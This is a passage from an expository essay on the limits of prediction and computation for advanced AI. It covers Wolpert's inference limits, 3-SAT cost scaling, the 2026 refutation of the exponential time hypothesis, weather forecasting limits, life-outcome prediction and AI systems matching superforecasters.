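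One such question is whether a certain program, G, always stops. G takes as input a program P and a record of the AI system's reasoning. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on the same input, P and the record together, and then prints something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops at once. If the system is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that always stop. But an accurate system can never reach that verdict about G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that reasoning, and G would have to print something different from what it prints, which is impossible.

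People who trust the system can follow this argument and conclude that G always stops, but their conclusion is only as justified as their trust. A second AI system that assumed the first was accurate could reach the same conclusion. A superintelligence that failed only on such problems would lose very little.

### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Laplace's intellect looks at the universe from outside. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, studied predictors that are part of the universe, most fully in *Physical limits of inference* (2008). He assumes only that people can set up a predictor to address a question and that it then gives a yes or a no. He counts a predictor as able to answer a question if some setup guarantees a correct output.

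The device can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers "yes", its answer wasn't no, and if it answers "no", its answer was no, so it is wrong either way. Every device therefore has at least one question about the universe that it can't answer correctly. The proof makes no assumption about the laws of physics, so it holds even if the device has unlimited computing power and perfect data, whether or not the universe is deterministic. The same reasoning applies to devices that observe the present or remember the past.

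A second device might answer that question easily, perhaps by waiting to read the first one's output. But Wolpert also proves that two devices can't both predict each other if people can set up each one freely, regardless of how they set up the other. People could set up the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer from the first. If both devices worked, their answers would have to be both the same and different. So a universe can't contain two independent predictors that are each right about everything.

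An everyday forecast can pose a similar problem to these trick questions if it changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a display in the room shows the probability that a colleague will open the window, and the colleague enjoys proving it wrong. If the colleague opens the window whenever the display shows less than 50% and leaves it shut otherwise, every number on the display is wrong. People usually react less sharply. If the chance that the colleague opens the window is 90% minus half the number displayed, then a display of 60% is exactly right. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct as long as people's reactions change smoothly with it. A forecaster can also avoid the problem by keeping the forecast private.

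Even with these limits, a part of a universe may be able to represent the whole. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), Wolpert shows that a universe could contain a computer that simulates that same universe, including the computer, if the laws of physics are computable and the universe can house a computer with unlimited memory. The simulation would not need to store an endless series of nested copies of itself, because Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can always work out its own text and use it without keeping a separate copy.

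This does not contradict the earlier counting argument, because a self-simulation stores only a starting state and some rules, and calculates the rest. The simulation needs a starting state that fits into the program and memory that can grow without limit, which our universe may not provide.

A computer that simulates itself and everything else step by step could represent the whole, but it couldn't predict the future. It must take at least one step to simulate each of its own steps, and more to simulate everything else, so it falls behind events. Wolpert proved in a 2001 paper that no computer can be certain of calculating correctly faster than the universe does.

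Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that in many problems the world is many orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't perceive the world's full state or store the best action for every situation. They expect this to remain true as computers improve, partly because the world contains those computers too. For example, when one agent's memory doubles, the memory of the other agents around it may also double.

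A small agent may therefore need to keep learning even in a world whose rules never change. Suppose an agent can store only one number, its estimate of the chance that the window is open, and the true chance is 80% in summer and 10% in winter. If it can never change the number, its best choice is 45%, which is 35 points off all year. If it keeps adjusting the number to recent experience, it will be nearly right except for a while after each change of season. A larger agent could learn the calendar and stop adjusting, but it would have the same problem with a pattern too large for it to store.

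*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) formalises Javed and Sutton's hypothesis about typical problems. It treats the agent as a small program running inside a larger, universal computer that also runs the agent's environment. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, for the agent, this is equivalent to acting in an environment with infinitely many states that it can only partly observe, and that adding memory never changes this. They propose measuring an agent by how well it can keep learning new predictions. In their experiments, ordinary deep neural networks struggled to keep learning, while simplified linear ones did better as they grew. The proof depends on an unbounded environment, so it doesn't show how much a large agent could learn about a bounded one, such as a single room.

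### When each halving buys one more switch

Suppose *n* switches control a building's heating, blinds and fans, and a long list of conditions restricts how people may set them. Each condition involves three switches, for example "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on". Deciding whether any combination of switch positions meets all the conditions is called 3-SAT. Checking one combination is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them.

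If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed budget buys twice as many operations after two years. Adding one switch doubles the number of settings from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹, so the larger number of operations is exactly enough for one more switch. The table assumes that checking a setting takes one operation and that renting a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second costs $2.74 an hour, the H100 price used earlier.

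| Switches | Today | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0.88 | 0.09 cents | 0.00008 cents |
| 80 | $920,000 | $900 | $0.88 |
| 100 | $970 billion | $940 million | $920,000 |
| 300 | 10⁷² dollars | 10⁶⁹ dollars | 10⁶⁶ dollars |

Cheaper computing helps much more with a problem that takes *n*³ operations. The 88 cents that now pays for 60 switches would pay for such a problem with *n* at about a million. After 20 years, the same money would pay for 70 switches, or for an *n* of about ten million.

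Even with faster progress in computing, the number of switches whose settings can all be checked grows slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply the effective compute available for AI by about ten each year. If that lasted a decade, compute would grow ten billion times, which is enough for 33 more switches. The minimum cost of the energy would eventually stop even this slow progress. At room temperature and today's electricity prices, erasing just one bit for each setting of 300 switches would cost about 10⁶² dollars.

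Better methods help more than cheaper chips with 3-SAT problems. For years, the fastest method with a guarantee for every 3-SAT problem took about 1.307ⁿ steps, where n is the number of true-or-false variables. With that method, each time the price of computing halves, the same budget can handle problems with about 2.6 more variables.

### Knowing the rules without knowing what follows

The conditions on the switches determine whether a valid setting exists, so someone who has read the whole list has all the information needed to answer, but may still not know the answer. An agent that knew every consequence of what it knew would be logically omniscient. The standard logic of knowledge, which Jaakko Hintikka set out in 1962, treats every agent as logically omniscient, because it counts an agent as knowing whatever is true in all the situations compatible with its information. A mathematical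 truth holds in all situations, so the agent counts as knowing every theorem, including the result of perfect play in chess.

No real agent is logically omniscient. Such an agent would know the answer to any 3-SAT problem as soon as it had read the conditions, however many variables there were. It could even tell whether any given program stops. Near-omniscience in Wentworth's sense comes close to requiring the same power, because the software he describes must answer arbitrary queries from its model.

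In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson suggests judging knowledge partly by how much work it takes to produce an answer. At the time, the largest number proved to be prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, and a computer can quickly print its digits. "The next prime after that one" specifies a larger prime just as precisely, but nobody would say that this made it known, because nobody knew a practical way to find its digits.

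An agent can still have sensible opinions about consequences it hasn't worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. If the far digits of π show no pattern that a fast program could exploit, the algorithm learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. It can later calculate a particular digit and become certain of it. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that more thinking can improve an agent's probabilities even without new data.

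### Processes without shortcuts

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its outcome. The idea is easiest to see in systems made of rows of black and white cells. One such system, Rule 90, does have a shortcut. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row. Simulating a million steps from a single black cell takes about a trillion updates. But the colour of any one cell depends on whether a certain binomial coefficient is odd, which can be checked by comparing two numbers of about twenty binary digits.

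Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. A cell becomes black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not both. The resulting pattern looks random, and Wolfram suspects that the rule has no comparable shortcut. In 2019 he offered prizes for answers to three questions about the pattern's central column, one of which is whether finding the *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* steps. Looking random is only weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because the digits of π look random too and there are fast ways to compute them.

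Some processes provably can't be shortened much. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, some questions that take *n*³ steps have no method that takes only *n*². But the proof constructs its questions by a trick like Turing's, and it doesn't apply to the weather or to a person's decisions. Matthew Cook proved that another system, Rule 110, can carry out any computation. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that if many processors working together could predict Rule 110 much faster than one, they could also speed up every problem that computers solve in a reasonable number of steps. Most computer scientists think that is impossible, but no one has proved it.

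The broad claim that most complicated natural processes are computationally irreducible remains unproved. Even if it is true, it concerns predicting a process in full detail. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld examined all 256 elementary cellular automaton rules to see whether a simpler rule could predict blocks of cells if some detail was discarded. They found a simpler rule for 240 of them, including Rule 110, but not for Rule 30.

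### What 2026 changed

Computer scientists call a problem NP if a proposed solution can be checked in a reasonable number of steps, meaning a number that grows with the input size *n* like *n*² or *n*³ and not like 2ⁿ. The P versus NP question is whether every NP problem can also be solved in a reasonable number of steps. A Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems still listed it as open in late November 2026. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every NP problem. 3-SAT is both NP and NP-hard.

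One way around hard problems is to accept an approximate answer. As Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, with a version that a computer can check. The result places exact limits on how good some approximations can be.

Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture in 2002. Suppose each of many people has to choose one of several colours, and every rule links two people so that either person's colour determines the other's. If some choice satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find by giving one person a colour, following the rules from person to person, and trying another colour if this fails. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some choice satisfies 99% of the rules from cases where no choice satisfies more than 1%.

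Earlier researchers had already worked out what the conjecture would imply. Suppose an organiser wants to divide guests between two rooms so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995 always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division. Guaranteeing a noticeably higher percentage is now known to be NP-hard. Similarly, suppose a city wants a camera on at least one end of every street. It is easy to place them using at most twice as many cameras as necessary, but guaranteeing at most 1.99 times as many is NP-hard. Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008 that the conjecture implies a limit of this kind for a whole family of problems where the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. These limits rule out fast methods only if P and NP are different.

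Another result from the same month went in the opposite direction. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. If ETH were true, each halving in the price of computing would let any method handle at most a fixed number of extra switches. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

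The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic released its own, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Anthropic's model found its method on 16 October without human input, and the method can also count how many settings meet the conditions. Both companies have proofs that the program Lean has checked. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower method than the one in its paper, but that method still refutes ETH. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, for which they had explored ideas with ChatGPT.

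The new methods take about

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

steps, where *O* hides a constant. The exponent is smaller than *cn* for any fixed *c* once *n* is large enough, because log log *n* / √(log *n*) tends to zero. It does so extremely slowly. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the formula would beat 1.307ⁿ only for problems with more than about 2⁵⁶⁰ switches, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that no method on the same general plan would bring any gain for 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, whatever its constants. The refutation therefore changes none of the costs in the table above.

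It changes the theory unevenly, because a method for 3-SAT helps with another problem only if people can translate that problem into 3-SAT without adding too many switches. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several problems that pass this test, including the one about street cameras. The test is harder to pass if the chosen corners must form a connected network, because the natural translation then needs about *n* log *n* switches. This makes the new method's exponent larger than *n*, so the method would be slower than trying every choice.

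*Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives a better translation for one difficult case. The task is to add or remove at most *k* friendships so that people form separate groups in which everyone is friends with everyone else. ETH had implied that the time required must grow exponentially with *k*, but the paper shows that it need not.

Other problems have not become any easier. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow points out that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of *n* cities, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Speeding up every NP problem in this way would require a far faster method for 3-SAT. Fortnow also notes that a result derived from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) may still be true, since the refutation removes only the argument for it.

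Many of those arguments can be repaired by relying on a weaker hypothesis from 1990, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) steps for any fixed *ε* above zero. The new methods don't threaten it, because for large *n* their exponents grow faster than *n*^0.99 or *n* raised to any other fixed power below 1. Even if this hypothesis also failed because somebody found a method with the exponent *n*^0.99, a problem with a million switches would still take about 2⁸⁷¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

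Within one month, AI systems proved one conjectured limit on computing and refuted another. An argument that a superintelligence could never do something is weaker if it rests on a hardness conjecture than if it rests on Turing's proof, even if experts have believed the conjecture for decades.

### Hard in the worst case

All these hardness results concern the worst case, and most problems people meet may be much easier. Engineers routinely use 3-SAT programs to check chip designs with hundreds of thousands of variables. This works because real designs have structure that lets the programs discard huge numbers of settings at once. In 2006 a team found a tour of 85,900 points on a chip and proved that it was the shortest. Researchers have also found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. The limits that follow from the Unique Games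 Conjecture also concern the worst case, and the method for separating quarrelling guests often does much better than 87.8%.

Approximation can greatly reduce the computation needed to answer a question. Suppose someone wants to know what fraction of the settings of 100 switches would keep the room below 20 °C. Checking all 2¹⁰⁰ settings would cost $970 billion at today's prices. Checking 10,000 at random gives an answer that is typically within half a percentage point, and 300 switches would require no more samples for the same accuracy. A forecaster can use the same method to predict whether the room will be stuffy at six, by running a coarse-grained model a few thousand times with slightly different assumptions and counting the results.

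Sampling fails when the question is whether any setting meets a rare condition. If only one setting in 2⁸⁰ does, 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. Some questions have no useful approximate answer. A 128-bit encryption key is one of about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and if the cipher is sound, a guess with 127 correct bits decrypts the message no better than a random guess.

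## What more compute and data have bought in forecasting

Meteorologists make forecasts every day and soon find out how accurate they were, so weather provides the longest record of how much extra computing and data improve forecasts. The records for people's lives and world events are shorter. Better methods have barely improved predictions about individual lives, while AI forecasts of world events went from no better than chance to roughly expert level in about three years.

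### One day per decade

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) estimates that forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Forecasters usually measure accuracy using air pressure about five kilometres up, which governs the weather over large areas. They compare the predicted departures from the seasonal average with the actual ones, and call a forecast useful while the correlation is above 60%. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that, by this standard, the best forecasts are useful for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier.

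The computing power behind the forecasts has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, so each extra day of forecast range, which took about a decade to gain, came with a hundredfold increase. If computing were the only cause, each doubling would have added about three and a half hours. In that case, at the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, forecasters on a fixed budget would wait nearly twelve years for the next day.

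Satellite data also improved forecasts. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere used to be much worse than those for the Northern, because the south is mostly ocean and has few weather stations. The gap nearly closed after 1999, when forecasting centres learned to use satellite data well.

Bauer and colleagues also describe a six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 that went badly wrong. Researchers traced the problem to a patch of the tropical East Pacific where there were few wind measurements, and a faster computer could not have supplied the missing ones. When they reran the forecast and kept that patch close to what had really happened there, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

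### The two-week limit

Zhang and colleagues tested how far better measurements could extend a forecast. They used the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts model, which divides the globe into cells about nine kilometres wide. For each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, they ran ten 20-day forecasts from slightly different starting states. In one set, the starting states differed by about as much as present measurement errors, and in the other by a tenth as much. Every run used the same model, so the forecasts drifted apart only because they had started differently.

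With present errors, the ten forecasts took 10 to 12 days to become as different from each other as randomly chosen days of the same season. With errors a tenth as large, they took 14 to 15 days. Forecasts stayed useful for 13 to 15 days instead of about 10.

Under the simple formula for chaos, another tenfold improvement would buy the same amount again. But the errors in these runs followed a different equation:

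dε/dt = (*a*ε + *b*)(1 − ε),

where ε is the squared error as a share of the largest it can get. The term *a*ε is ordinary exponential growth. The term *b* stands for errors that spread upwards from small, fast processes such as thunderstorms, and it is there even if the starting state is almost perfect.

Suppose *a* is 0.5 a day and *b* is 0.001 a day (rates invented for this example), ε starts at 1%, and the forecast is useful until ε reaches 50%. The forecast is then useful for 8.8 days. Measurements ten times as precise make the starting ε a hundred times smaller, which adds 3.5 days. The next tenfold improvement adds about two hours, and a perfect starting state would add less than two minutes more. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect that improvements beyond the first tenfold would extend real forecasts by only hours or even minutes.

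The predictability limit applies to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Features smaller than 200 kilometres become unpredictable in less than three days. Forecasts of the large systems could still reach three to five days further ahead, which would take 30 to 50 years at a gain of one day per decade.

The estimate depends on the model correctly simulating how errors grow. A single pair of ten-day runs with a finer-resolution American model showed similar error growth. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), by the original team, defended it.

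### AI models that skip the physics

Conventional weather models solve the equations for moving air. AI weather models instead learn to predict the global weather map 6 or 24 hours ahead from the current one, and they forecast further ahead by using each output as the next input. Most of them learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

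AI forecasting models now beat the best physical models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computation, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Once trained, an AI model can often run on a single GPU. AI models are still worse than physical models at forecasting record-breaking extremes, and they depend on physical models for their training data.

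In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of weather model on the same data. For the best model, ten times as many training examples cut the error by a factor of up to 3.2. With a fixed amount of computing, training on more examples worked better than building a larger model.

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, found that their weather models' error fell along a smooth curve as computing increased over a thousandfold range. But when they trained two larger models, one with nearly 40 times as much computing as the top of that range, both levelled off before reaching the error that the curve predicted. They suspect that the amount and resolution of the data had become the limit. Their training data cover 38 years, which longer training runs have to reuse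 many times, and only one more year of weather can be added each year.

Both studies measured errors six hours ahead, so neither shows how many days of useful forecast the extra training would add.

### Small errors that grow too slowly

AI weather models may also misrepresent how predictable the weather is. In physical models, very small errors grow fastest, so each further gain in measurement precision improves forecasts less. In AI models, small errors grow at the same moderate rate as larger ones, so someone who estimated the limits of forecasting from an AI model alone would overestimate the benefit of more precise measurements.

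Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested the explanation on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which represent large weather systems, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on records of it that varied in completeness. The network trained on the complete record reproduced the explosive growth of small errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained only on the slow variables at long intervals.

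The same pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei that comes in versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version's forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, but its small errors grew more like those in a physical model. The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day, so some of the drop may come from errors that accumulate with each step.

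AI models can also run backwards in time, reconstructing past weather from later conditions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one that gave useful reconstructions up to 6.5 days back, while a matching forward model gave useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. Running a physical model backwards makes errors explode almost at once, because friction and mixing have erased the information needed to recover the earlier state. The AI model succeeds because its coarse-grained version of the atmosphere leaves out most of these processes.

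With present methods, extra detail makes forecasts worse, though it couldn't harm an ideal one. This supports the view that a system can predict what people care about better by leaving some detail out.

### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to make 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020. Because they knew what weather had followed, they could work backwards through the model to find small changes to the starting state that would have improved each forecast. These changes were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

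The changes cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every forecast. When Vonich and Hakim adjusted a subset of 61 forecasts over a longer period, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. They argued that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable on large scales, and that small errors may affect large weather systems less than physical models suggest.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the outcome. GraphCast also leaves out the small disturbances that would have upset a real forecast. Those disturbances did happen in 2020, but the adjusted starting states could make up for their effects in advance. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. If the adjustments had mainly corrected mistakes in the estimate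 of the atmosphere's starting state, Pangu-Weather's error should have fallen nearly as much as GraphCast's.

The same two researchers, Vonich and Hakim, have since become less sure of their conclusion. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each of 36 dates in 2017. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 36.7 million in the model, reduced the error on the tenth day by 71%. So a large improvement from adjusting the starting state does not show that the adjustments found the true state of the atmosphere.

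Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states then fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. These gains are better evidence of real mistakes in the starting data, though both models could share the same faults. They now say it is uncertain whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer forecasting limit, because they can't tell meaningful correction from fitting to a known answer.

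### Ten times the computing in five fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares performance with computing power in weather forecasting and four other fields. Its weather data come from the US agency NOAA, whose average error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F (3.2°C) in 1972 to 3.0°F (1.7°C) in 2017.

| Field | Gain with ten times the computing | Data points | Variation explained |
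|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature three days ahead | Error 0.33 °F smaller | 22 | 94% |
| Chess | 242 rating points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 104 | 49% |
| Protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil drilling by BP | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 33 | 85% |

In every field, performance rose by a fixed amount each time computing grew tenfold, so steady progress needed exponentially more computing. This supports Wentworth's position as long as prices keep falling exponentially, because a constant budget then brings steady gains. But the linear trend for weather can't continue indefinitely. Nine more tenfold increases would bring the temperature error to zero, which is impossible if the weather has any limit of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe.

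A fixed gain can also be larger than it sounds. In chess, a 242-point rating advantage means that the stronger player scores about four points for each one the opponent scores. A hundred times the computing raises that ratio to sixteen to one. By July 2021 the best chess program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached, enough to score about 98 points out of 100. The slow return on computing was still enough for chess programs to dominate human players completely, though Guinn took it as a sign that superintelligent machines would be only marginally better than people.

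The percentages in the table probably overstate computing's contribution. Satellites, software and computers all improved over the same decades, so a simple comparison with computing power attributes their joint effect to computing alone. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields run experiments to check that more computing helps before they pay for it. Those experiments show that computing helps, but not that it accounts for 94% of the progress. The paper cites a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Kasparov, whom Deep Blue beat several years later with far more hardware.

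Some of the evidence is also limited. Only five of about 200 papers on protein shapes gave enough information to estimate the computing used. For oil, the researchers planned to study four companies but had usable data for only one.

### Predicting individual lives

More computing has helped least with predictions about individual people. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017 and reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15 for children in an American survey, including school grades, perseverance, and whether the household had struggled to pay for basic needs. The survey had followed more than 4,000 families since the children were born (*Predictability of Complex Systems*, 2025). The teams received thousands of variables from birth to age nine.

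The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and hardship, and about a twentieth in the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that even the winning entry did little better than predicting the average. Computing power was hardly the constraint, since the teams could use any method and complicated methods gained them almost nothing.

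To find out why, some of the organisers and other researchers went back and interviewed 40 of the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, combine what they heard with a standard way of splitting the average squared error in two:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(E[*Y* | *X*] − *f*(*X*))²].

Here *X* is what the survey recorded, *Y* is the outcome, and *f*(*X*) is the prediction. The first term on the right is how much outcomes differ among people with identical records. The second is how far the model's prediction is from the best one possible from those records.

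Suppose two families gave the same answers to every survey question, but one child later has a neighbour who helps with homework. That child's average grade is 3.5 and the other's is 2.5. The best prediction for both is 3.0, which is off by 0.5 for each child. A better algorithm or a faster computer can bring a model's prediction closer to 3.0, but it can't remove the remaining error, because nothing in the records distinguishes the children. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) conclude that we should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large data sets.

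The second term may have been large too. Four thousand families is a small sample for thousands of variables, and the models might have found patterns in a survey of four million that they couldn't find in this one. The challenge alone can't show how much of the error comes from each term.

The Fragile Families Challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) makes that less likely. It describes millions of models, thousands for each of hundreds of outcomes, and their predictions were still poor.

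### AI against expert forecasters

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

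The main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares the probabilities that AI systems give for future events with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It grades forecasts by Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

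*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a live 2023 tournament than a forecast of 50% on every question. In the early ForecastBench results, where lower scores are better, the best models scored about 0.122 even when they could see the crowd's forecast. The general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters 0.096.

Scores then improved by about 0.015 in a year. On a later scale that adjusts for question difficulty, superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, and Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match them in November 2026, give or take about a year. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their score by 2028.

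Parity came sooner than that. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. No AI system had done that before, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

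Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. *Foresight Arena* attributes progress in the field to search and combining forecasts as well as to larger models. A model without access to recent news would lack much of the information the experts had, however much computing it used. Nobody has separated these contributions well enough to say how much a tenfold increase in computing alone would improve forecasts.

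### How good is the evidence of parity?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are competing with forecasts people made in 2024. The comparison depends on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

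Another weakness of the results on market questions is that forecasters can see the current market price and may copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so their similar scores may mean only that both stayed near the price.

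When people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time, the people did better. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results of quarterly contests between bots and professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, but there is no sign of the gap closing in that year. According to the same review, professionals still led individual bots on the site's current leaderboard.

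Claims based on testing AI on questions whose answers are already known may be unreliable, since information about the outcome can leak into the search results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions from 2024, but cautions that the benchmark is relatively easy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has matched human forecasters but not meaningfully outperformed them. But it looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. The prediction was about the limit of possible performance, and AI has reached the human level without any clear sign of slowing down on ForecastBench.

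We can't tell from a forecaster's score how much forecasts could still improve. If an event has a 30% chance, the best possible forecast is 30%, which will score 0.21 on average. If better information could settle the question in advance, the best possible score is zero. Nobody knows what share of ForecastBench questions is of each kind, so an average of 0.09 could be close to the best possible score or far from it. Similarly, forecasters may fail to beat the market price because it is already close to the best possible forecast, or because they all read the same news as the people who set it.

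### When a plateau is a ceiling

Neural networks can forecast the weather well after learning from 40 years of data. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz and others long doubted that anyone could do this from past records alone, and one estimate put the necessary record at 10³⁰ years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the estimate assumed forecasters would search for a past day when the atmosphere looked almost exactly as it does today and copy what happened next. Such days practically never occur. The estimate may have been correct for that method, but it didn't limit forecasting in general, because a neural network can learn how storms develop in one region and apply this to another.

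The AI weather models that levelled off in 2026 could be a similar case. They all learned from one data set with grid cells about 25 kilometres wide, and they might improve again with finer data or a network that learns more from each example. A steady trend is no safer as a guide. If weather forecasts kept reaching one day further ahead each decade, they would pass Zhang and colleagues' limit within about 50 years.

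Evidence of a limit on predictability has to come from the system being forecast. Zhang and colleagues provided such evidence by simulating nearly identical atmospheres, which drifted apart without any forecaster being involved. But this evidence is only as reliable as the model's treatment of small disturbances, which the 30-day experiments called into question.

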